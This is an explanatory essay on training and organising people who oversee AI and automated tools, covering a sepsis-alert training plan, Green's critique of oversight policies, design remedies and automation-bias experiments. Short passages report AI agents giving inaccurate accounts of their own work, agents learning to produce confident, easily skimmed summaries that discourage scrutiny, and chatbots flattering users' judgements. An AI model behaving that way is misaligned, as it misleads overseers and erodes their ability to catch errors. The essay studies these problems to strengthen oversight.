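A hospital could combine these proposals to train the nurses and doctors who oversee a sepsis alert. One such alert, the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The training would have six steps.

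1. **Practise without the alert, up to a pass mark.** Trainees assess recorded cases from the chart alone and decide who has sepsis and what to do. This gives them a judgement of their own to set against the alert's, and gives the hospital a baseline for detecting deskilling later. Trainees who can't recognise sepsis may learn to doubt the alert, but they have nothing better to replace it with. The cases need answers that experts have agreed on beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers from three hospitals agreed on when sepsis began in only 36% of cases.

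2. **Learn where the alert fails in this hospital.** Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. At the University of Michigan, this works out at roughly 25 sepsis cases caught, 16 missed and 160 false alarms per 1,000 encounters. The threshold score itself ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a trainer needs local figures. Trainees should also know that scores vary a lot in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. This step corrects their expectations, but on its own it would be a lecture.

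3. **Work through cases with seeded errors of several types.** Correct outputs make up the rest of the set. One case might be a patient with sepsis whom the alert never flags, another a false alarm, a third a score based on an outdated laboratory value. If the system also suggests treatment, the set should include unsafe doses. Difficult patients belong in it too: Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that an AI treatment adviser beat the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. Raka and colleagues would start with one obvious type of error and move on to subtler ones. Trainees record their own assessment before they see the output, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. The aim is to make checking routine, including for patients about whom the system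 is silent.

4. **Give feedback immediately after each case.** The trainer reveals whether the output was right and which entry in the chart would have settled it. Otherwise, a trainee who accepts a wrong output may leave the session trusting the alert more. Trainees also rate how confident they are that they caught every error, then compare this with their score, an exercise that Raka and colleagues propose. Feedback is meant to correct trust in the system and in oneself.

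5. **Practise overriding and escalating.** Trainees dismiss a false alarm and record why, start treatment when no alert has fired, and call a senior colleague when they are unsure. Someone should argue with them. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, a nurse followed a script that urged doctors to change their minds, and succeeded 5% of the time. Calling for help should count as a good response, since the share of unsafe doses that doctors either stopped or referred to a senior colleague was 92%. This step is meant to turn a doubt into an action.

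6. **Repeat at set intervals, and after every significant update.** The hospital tests trainees again on new seeded errors and on cases without the alert. This is meant to slow forgetting and to reveal who needs more practice. EDPS adds that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Neither the EDPS nor Raka and colleagues say how many months should pass between sessions, and a hospital would have to work this out from its own results.

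Each step has a plausible purpose, but that doesn't show that the whole programme works. Raka and colleagues, whose framework is the closest to this programme, say their framework still needs testing.

### Will trainees learn to distrust everything?

Trainees who spend an afternoon watching a system fail may conclude that it is no good. The experiment on willingness to pay is therefore ambiguous evidence for practical training, because a general loss of confidence in the AI would produce the same result as better judgement about when to rely on it.

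The risk is serious with sepsis alerts because most of them are false. In another validation of the Epic model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports roughly 24 false alerts for every true one when each prediction is scored separately. Staff who see this every day hardly need to be taught to doubt the alerts. If training makes them dismiss true alerts along with false ones, patients with sepsis wait longer for antibiotics.

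Doctors can also be too suspicious of AI even without training. Festor and colleagues' participants stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which made them about 2.9 times as likely to stop an unsafe recommendation as a safe one. If every stopped safe dose counted as an error, overriding at that ratio would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 26% of the time. This is too harsh on the doctors, who may have replaced one safe dose with another, but it shows that there is little room for extra distrust.

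Advocates can reply that good training includes correct outputs and penalises trainees for rejecting them. Raka and colleagues explicitly want to correct both over-trust and under-trust. Whether this works is an empirical question. The objection would be much weaker if trained overseers caught more errors than an untrained group without rejecting more correct outputs, but it would stand if training had only made them more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also calls for any test to measure errors caught and correct outputs rejected together.

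### Will they learn only the errors they were shown?

A trainer can stage only a limited number of failures, and the next one may look different. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each one required, and looked for skills on which a language model was wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a trainee who had memorised it would have had no warning about almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's mistakes. A lower error-rate cut-off would cover more errors, but trainees would have more patterns to remember and more correct answers to doubt.

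Stringham and colleagues then taught people such patterns. This helped them predict when the model would fail, but the study found no improvement in the combined accuracy of people and AI. One possible reason is that people who know when to distrust an answer may still not know the right one, which is also why the sepsis programme starts with unaided practice.

The best reply is that training should teach people how to check an output more than it teaches them a list of errors. A person who forms an initial opinion, traces the output back to the chart and asks what is missing could catch a failure that nobody has staged. Raka and colleagues similarly think the lasting skill is the ability to adjust as tools change. But a routine that trainees learned on five types of error may still work only on those five.

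To test whether training helps staff catch types of error they haven't practised, a hospital could leave one type out of the training, such as scores based on outdated laboratory values, and include it in the test. Trained staff would have to catch more of these errors than untrained staff without rejecting more correct outputs, and do so again after the next software update. If they did better only on the types they had practised, the training could still be worthwhile where those errors are common or especially dangerous, but the hospital would need new training cases whenever the system began to fail in new ways.

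## Two opposing views: oversight stays symbolic, or design and organisation matter more

The case for practical training assumes that overseers could catch many more errors if someone taught them how. Two groups doubt this. Sceptics of human oversight think people often fail at the task however much training they get, so governments should not rely on them without proof. Advocates of better design and organisation think people can do the task, but not with software that hides errors or a workload that leaves no time to look for them. A hospital persuaded by the sceptics might never switch on the CT tool, while one persuaded by the design argument would use it but improve the interface and staffing before paying for another course.

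### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, sets out the sceptical case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments let agencies use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
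2. People are mostly unable to do what this condition requires.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safer.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as a safeguard unless they have evidence that it works.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can't do what the policies require. Their requirements differ, and each has its own problems.

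The weakest policies only forbid an agency to decide *solely* by algorithm, so it can comply by having an official click "approve" on every output. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions in this way. Laux (2023) explains in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that critics fear even a nominal human role takes a system outside the rule, although European data protection authorities want more than "a token gesture". Legislators still use this wording. Just Tech's overview of US bills, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, lists some under which businesses are "prohibited from solely relying" on AI, and others that require a human to make the final decision.

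Many policies go further and give an official the final say. This helps only if the official departs from the algorithm's advice in the right cases. But the studies that Green reviews mostly suggest that people follow bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Working conditions make this worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes the researcher as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

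The strictest policies require *meaningful* oversight, by people who understand the algorithm and resist automation bias. Explaining how the algorithm works is a common remedy, but it may not be enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of using the algorithm. This is evidence against the hope that overseers will learn to do so through use, but it doesn't rule out that the practice with staged failures proposed by advocates of training could help.

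The overseer's job may also be contradictory. Laux, drawing on Green, notes that organisations tend to introduce an AI system when it outperforms people at a task, and then ask people to correct it.

Promising human oversight does harm of its own if people can't provide it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The defendant had objected that the vendor kept its method secret. The court allowed the score partly because the judge, not the score, decides the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. But a judge who can't tell when the score is wrong gives the defendant little protection, and Green argues that reasoning like the court's legitimises the tool without fixing it.

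Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after face recognition software produced a wrong match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. This was partly fair, because a match is only a lead and the detectives should have checked it. But his explanation drew attention away from the department's decision to use the software.

### The moral crumple zone

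*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as intended but then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The automatic safety system switched on emergency pumps. The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

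The automation was right about the pumps, and the operators overrode it. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but stresses that they had misleading information and worked at a plant whose managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

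Practising for a jammed valve might have led the operators to suspect one sooner, but they would still have lacked the indicator. Training may even make it easier to blame an overseer. If a radiologist with a certificate in resisting automation bias misses a bleed, the hospital can argue that the radiologist knew the risk.

The overseer is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. No course can prepare anyone to take over in that time. But the driver's job was to monitor the car throughout, without waiting for an alert, so the late warning explains only part of the failure.

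*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses ration shops in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When the system denied someone food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible. Naming an overseer would make someone responsible, but that would be fair only if the overseer could still hand over the food after a denial.

### Proof before use

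Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any proposed form of human oversight with evidence. If the evidence didn't exist, the agency would have to produce it by running experiments in which people work with the algorithm. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

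Green's proposal is compatible with practical training, as long as someone tests the training first. Under it, a welfare office that wanted to use an algorithm to flag suspicious claims would have to test, before launch, whether its caseworkers reject enough wrong flags without rejecting too many right ones. If caseworkers with practical training passed and those without it failed, the office would have a reason to make training a condition of using the algorithm.

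An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly proposes that the assessment of every high-risk system under the AI Act include a randomised trial of human oversight. If overseers could not prevent a system's biases, it could not be used in its current form. Laux sees much merit in Green's demand for evidence, at least where there is a workable benchmark. A reduction in deaths and injuries is a clear benchmark, but a test score for fairness could give a false impression of certainty.

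An algorithm may still be worth using when human oversight of it fails testing. If the CT tool misses fewer bleeds than radiologists working alone, patients may be better off with it even if the radiologists' checks add nothing. A public hospital could argue this under Green's proposal, but it would have to defend the tool's accuracy openly instead of citing the radiologist's checks as a safeguard.

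### Green's evidence and the defenders' reply

Most of the evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from overseers who had not practised on the algorithm's failures. For an experiment in 2019, Green and Yiling Chen recruited laypeople online, who read a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and made a decision. Green also draws on studies of working judges and police officers, which are closer to real oversight, but a law degree or police training doesn't teach what a particular algorithm's mistakes look like.

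Green's doubts about training rest partly on older research, which Laux identifies as a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey and a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, both about automation that predates modern AI. The review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Yet Manzey also co-wrote the experiment that Sterz and colleagues cite in favour of showing trainees a system's errors, so whether training helps depends a great deal on what it consists of.

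Green accepts that training might help, and treats the upper limit of what it can achieve as "an open empirical question". The evidence suggests that people without specific practice often oversee algorithms badly, and that governments have relied on them anyway. It doesn't show that people can't oversee algorithms, but Green's conclusion about policy requires only that nobody has yet shown the oversight to work.

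Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes Laux, defend human oversight but agree with critics that it fails easily and may sometimes be beyond human ability. They argue that it works only if an organisation deliberately assigns people to the role, trains them and gives them a defined place in its structure. They add that it may need several layers, such as a radiologist who corrects single outputs, developers who look for problems across many cases, and a compliance officer who can order changes. Experiments in which one person accepts or rejects advice on a screen test only the first of these layers.

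Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding kinds of success. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people and AI together outperform either alone. An overseer who never achieves synergy could still prevent serious harm.

Defenders of human oversight can point to some successes. Green's own review includes a study in which staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice, drivers who took over from their cars in time, and millions of people who spotted chatbots' mistakes. These examples show that oversight sometimes works, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people know only about the errors they caught.

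### Design before training

Mitchell and colleagues write that "Oversight degrades the overseer." They expect people who supervise AI agents to lose skills because of the work itself, a problem that a course before deployment can't solve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same effect in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills decline, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in.

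An AI agent that processes welfare claims might collect records, work out which rules apply, calculate the payment and draft a letter, asking a caseworker for permission along the way. To check this work properly, the caseworker has to follow the agent's plan, the records and the agent's account of what it did, which may be inaccurate. Because most requests are routine, the caseworker may start approving them quickly. After a year of calculating few claims unaided, the caseworker may find it harder to recognise a wrong payment.

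Hasty approvals could also affect the agent if its developer treats approval as a sign of good work and retrains the agent on it. The agent may then start to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would give the caseworker even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk of this loop follows from how developers train such systems, but they don't measure it.

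Their remedies fall into six categories, and training is only one. The welfare office could make changes in the other five before it pays for more courses:

- **Friction:** The caseworker records a view of the claim before seeing the agent's, and the agent can't stop a payment without explicit verification.
- **Decision design:** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes together, and software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement, such as the arithmetic.
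- **Monitoring:** The office plants known errors, and watches for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- **Workload:** Caseworkers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Roles:** The office stops rewarding caseworkers for the number of claims they close, and nobody approves an output from which they benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to be trained, including through regular work without AI and practice in noticing their own fatigue. But using a trained skill depends on the overseer's judgement in the moment, which long sessions wear down. Breaks, rotations, planted errors and audits can still work when that judgement is failing.

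Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for someone to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also dispute the view that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and no interface can fully make up for hours of continuously approving actions.

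The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedies. Much of the evidence about AI agents is early and comes from programmers' accounts of their own work, and a few of the monitoring measures are new proposals. One of the best-known design remedies, recording one's own view first, did not help the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, notes that the AI in that study failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice, so the remedy may still work elsewhere. But design changes evidently need testing as much as training courses do.

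Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring also has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing cases properly. A caseworker who knows that the office tracks review times can leave each claim open for an extra minute without reading it.

### Organisation before training

Laux distinguishes two reasons why overseers may fail, a lack of competence and the wrong incentives. Training addresses competence, but it does little to change the incentives of a radiologist whom the hospital judges by scans per hour, or of an outside auditor who hopes the vendor will hire them again.

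Laux's answer comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and divide power because they don't assume that officials will always be able and honest, and this built-in distrust gives citizens a reason to trust the system. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from it, mainly for public institutions:

- **Justification:** The institution shows that its overseers are competent, preferably with test results.
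- **Periodical mandates:** Auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client.
- **Collective decisions:** More than one person decides.
- **Limited powers:** Oversight bodies check each other.
- **Accountability:** People can appeal against decisions, and negligent overseers may be liable.
- **Transparency:** The public can find out how the oversight works and how well it performs.

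Before spending more on training, a public hospital that followed these principles would publish its test results, rotate its auditors and let patients appeal. It would probably also have several radiologists decide difficult scans together.

Laux expects each of these principles to improve incentives where it applies, but is less certain about their effect on competence. Rotating auditors could even reduce competence, because new auditors need time to learn. Group decisions may cancel out individual mistakes or amplify them. Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to improve judgement, and suggests that the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches would need a third person if it were meant to improve competence. So a well-organised hospital would still need radiologists who can recognise a subtle bleed.

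Others who put organisation first also support training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as an organisational problem before an interface problem, but its principles include training with known-wrong cases. They also include authority, meaning that overseers should not be penalised for overriding an output in a workplace that measures throughput. In a chapter on Article 14, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink examines three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. Of these, training mainly improves comprehension.

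Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, goes further and disputes that oversight is a skill people carry from one workplace to another. Banks argues that expertise develops through interaction with colleagues, developers and the people affected by decisions. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan might once have asked a colleague. A tool that displays a precise probability can remove the reason to ask, and over time the radiologist may become less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

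A hospital that followed Banks would first protect time for colleagues to discuss cases, including those they disagree on. It would also have radiologists and developers work together on the tool's data and monitoring. If checking depends on relationships, a course that trains individuals away from their team misses part of what they need.

Banks offers a theory but doesn't measure how many errors such relationships catch. The 49% figure is for chatbots and may not apply to a CT tool, which doesn't flatter its users. A colleague's objection may also have little effect. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, a nurse who urged doctors to change their minds rarely succeeded, though the nurse was following a script and was a poor substitute for a trusted colleague.

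### Four disputed questions

Advocates of practical training, sceptics such as Green, and those who put design or organisation first disagree on four questions that researchers can test.

| Question | Training advocates | Sceptics | Design or organisation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does practical training improve the detection of errors? | Yes, if it includes failures and feedback | Unproven, so agencies should have to show it | Only if the evidence is visible and there is time to look |
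| Does the gain last, and does it cover rare errors? | Yes, with refreshers and a general routine for checking | Doubtful without proof from the real task | Not if daily work with AI erodes the skill |
| Do people who detect an error override it? | More often, if they have rehearsed it | Often not, even when they have the final say | It depends on authority, workload and incentives |
| Can people check a system that is better at the task than they are? | Yes, if they can trace outputs back to evidence | Mostly not | Perhaps, with automated checks and several layers of oversight |

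A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another, because the effects multiply. Suppose a radiologist notices half the CT tool's errors but acts on only half of those, because overriding the tool means an argument with a senior colleague. The radiologist then overrides 25% of the errors. If practical training raises the share of errors noticed to 80%, the share overridden rises to 40%. If half the gain in noticing later fades, the share overridden falls to about 33%.

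If the hospital instead buys no training but makes overriding easy, so that the radiologist acts on 90% of doubts, the radiologist overrides 45% of errors, more than with training alone. With both changes, the share rises to 72%. These figures are invented, but they show how a successful course could have a disappointing effect in one hospital and a large one in another.

If overriding the tool is easier, radiologists will also override it more often when it is right. If the tool is rarely wrong, these mistaken overrides could outnumber the extra errors caught, unless training helps radiologists tell which of their doubts are justified.

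## Laboratory tests of training with staged failures

Long before hospitals had AI tools, psychologists were testing whether practice on failures helps people catch errors. The most direct experiments, by Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, compared people who had experienced failures of an automated aid with people who had only been told that it could fail. The aid was conventional automation, not AI, and the researchers scripted each failure in advance.

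According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of older automation in settings such as aviation overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag and followed their incorrect advice. The report also finds evidence of similar automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This similarity makes the older experiments relevant to AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the same training would work as well.

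### A simulated spacecraft and its diagnostic aid

Participants in the Berlin experiments looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Its five subsystems kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within a safe range. They ran automatically until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings. Participants then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair.

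An automated aid called AFIRA sounds an alarm when a fault occurs and displays a diagnosis with the steps needed to fix it. Either function can fail. A missing alarm can lead to an omission error, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to a commission error.

The operator can check AFIRA against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent changes. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's log records which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they could measure complacency even when AFIRA was right. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, which kept them from giving AFIRA their full attention.

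*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which 56 engineering students diagnosed faults. Fourteen worked without an aid, and 42 used one of three versions of an automated aid called AFIRA. For one fault, AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers had told all the AFIRA users that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Ignorance of the task is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes, because participants had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults without AFIRA before using it.

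### People learn about the failure they have met

Manzey and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which 24 people used AFIRA. Some met wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only learned that failures might occur. Those who had met wrong diagnoses were less complacent afterwards, checking more of the relevant readings before accepting AFIRA's diagnoses. The training did not eliminate the risk of accepting a wrong diagnosis. Across both groups, 21% of participants did so in the test, mostly people who tended not to check properly.

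The same three researchers had reported a limit to this kind of training in a 2006 conference paper. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked more when AFIRA displayed a diagnosis, but they did not look at the system more often when AFIRA gave no alarm. They had learned that a diagnosis could be wrong, but apparently not that an alarm could fail to sound.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then staged missed alarms instead. They warned 24 engineering students that AFIRA could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, AFIRA handled all ten faults correctly for half the students and gave the other half no alarm for two of the ten. The second group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so anyone who overlooked a missed alarm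 would find out before training ended.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% made an omission error, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised on missed alarms. The analysis covered 23 students, and the percentages fit eight of ten students and two of eleven. Practice evidently changed how students worked, because those who had practised opened about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with 14 in the other group.

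AFIRA missed another fault soon afterwards, but the groups hardly differed. The error rate was 22.2% among those who had only received the warning and 18.2% among those with practice. The first group had learned from one real failure roughly what the second group had learned in training. Practice let people learn this before the test. In a hospital, that would mean learning it before a patient is at risk. A radiologist who misses a bleed may not learn from it as quickly as these students did, because they may not hear about it for days, or ever.

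On the last fault in the test, AFIRA did raise the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of participants followed it, and practice on missed alarms made no difference. That practice hadn't made people check AFIRA's earlier diagnoses more carefully either, as both groups had opened about 60% of the relevant readings. Careful checking did help with this error, since participants who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

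Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a person whose trust in each function depends on how it has performed judges the aid more accurately than someone who distrusts all of it after one mistake. But this also means that a trainer has to stage failures of every function. A nurse who has practised only on a sepsis alert's false alarms may be no better prepared for a patient whom the alert never flags.

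A later experiment left a longer gap, of a week, between training and test. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system. The automation was fully reliable for some participants, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses for others, and sometimes missed faults for the rest. In the test, people who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust created by the training disappeared during the test. Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did, so a course that covers only missed faults could leave out the more dangerous failure.

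### One wrong diagnosis at the start

The clearest evidence that experiencing a failure can reduce commission errors comes from a study of 88 engineering students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, again warned all the students to check AFIRA's diagnoses. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the live session was wrong. AFIRA then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Of the students who had received the earlier wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed this last one, compared with 20.4% of the rest.

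| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

This was not quite training, because the first failure came during the session itself. Nobody explained the failure, but the simulation gave feedback by keeping the alarm light red if an operator ordered the wrong repair. A CT tool has no such light, so someone would have to tell the radiologist that the tool was wrong.

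The researchers expected more errors after a long run of correct diagnoses, but the totals don't show this. However, the measured benefit of seeing an early failure was smaller after the longer run. After five correct diagnoses, the group that had seen an early failure made no errors, while the group that hadn't made six. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, they made two and three errors respectively. With 22 people in each group, this could easily be chance, but most of the measured benefit came from people who had seen AFIRA fail about half an hour earlier.

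The students' checking behavior suggests a longer effect. Among those who worked the full two hours, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and this gap did not shrink measurably over the session. Their trust in AFIRA fell sharply after the first failure but returned to its starting level after about 20 correct diagnoses. A hospital that only asked its staff how much they trusted a tool could therefore conclude that the training had worn off when staff were still checking carefully.

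### Looking but not seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked which readings the participant had opened and what these had shown. Of the eleven people who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed, which is ordinary complacency, but the other five had opened all of them.

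Four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right, but it had been much lower. The fourth had opened two readings but couldn't recall how they related to each other, which was the important clue. Only one of the eleven followed AFIRA despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 people who caught the wrong diagnosis, just four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

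The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The operator checks the readings without taking in what they show. This is similar to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it.

Four people is a small sample, and they gave their answers after making the decision. Someone who had just accepted AFIRA's diagnosis might have remembered the readings as fitting it. The experiment with 56 students offers some support that doesn't depend on memory. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the mistake spent more time than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent the same time as they had when AFIRA was right.

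More checking would not have helped these 11 people, because they had already opened everything, and an audit of the log would have found their work complete. A radiologist could also scroll through every image of a scan that the CT tool had marked clear and still not notice the bleed. A minimum viewing time might only make people look longer without noticing more. Training might do more if it tested what people had noticed. For example, before trainees opened a reading, a trainer could ask them what reading would prove the diagnosis wrong, and then have them write down what they found. The Berlin group didn't test such exercises, so this remains a guess.

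Experiencing a failure clearly made people open more readings, but it is unclear whether it also reduced looking without seeing, because only two of the eleven people who erred had experienced an earlier failure.

People tend to skip more checks when checking takes more effort. In the experiment with 56 students, participants opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis. When they also had to operate the system to distinguish between two possible faults, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. Those with the most automated version of AFIRA, which carried out the whole repair after one confirmation, skipped the most steps on these difficult faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so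 took extra work.

### Explaining the error without staging it

Some older experiments tested what people can learn about an aid's mistakes without experiencing staged ones. *Automation*, a final report for NASA by Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes several. Students steered a simulated aircraft symbol, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. An automated aid announced most events that needed a response. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

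In the first experiment, 80 students worked with or without the aid. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who used it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid was still useful overall, since its users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

On average, though, the students believed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still left much of the monitoring to it. This fits poorly with the view of some advocates of training that people miss errors mainly because they trust a system more than its record warrants. A course that only lowered the students' opinion of the aid might not have made them watch the gauges.

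A second experiment compared three kinds of training among 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some participants were told that they *could* check the aid against the gauges, and others were told that they *must*. A third group was told to check every instruction and was also taught how people over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

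Participants who learned only that they could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those who heard about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Neither telling people that they must check nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction helped reliably. None of the three kinds of instruction reduced omission errors. Skitka et al. (2000) published this experiment in *Automation bias and errors* and report the same result for the training.

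A good explanation can reduce commission errors without any practice on failures, which weakens the claim that only experience works. This finding also suggests that the comparison group in a training trial should get a good explanation, not just a warning that the system may be wrong. But participants who got the best explanation still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions, and they were no better at noticing events that the aid hadn't announced.

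Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. This result is only loosely relevant to the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, because the pairs shared one display instead of checking separately, and the second student had 75 multiplication problems to work through while monitoring.

*Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) also tested explanation, with air traffic controllers who used an automated tool to look for aircraft on conflicting paths in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. One group learned about this weakness beforehand.

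These controllers trusted the tool less in the situations where it was weak, as intended, but their overall performance was no better than the other group's. They reported more real conflicts and also more conflicts that did not exist. In signal detection terms, the explanation changed their response criterion but did not make them better at telling real conflicts from false ones. This may be a good trade in air traffic control, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a collision. The result shows that people can know where a tool is weak without being able to tell which of its outputs are wrong.

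### Reduced or prevented?

Some of Green's doubts about training come from Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects beginners and experts, whether they work alone or in teams. It adds that people can't overcome complacency with simple practice.

The experiments support the review's conclusion if "prevented" means that the errors stop. After practice on missed alarms, about one in five students still overlooked the next missed alarm. Students who had seen AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis still occasionally accepted another wrong diagnosis. The most discouraging result was that three-quarters of participants followed a wrong diagnosis regardless of their training.

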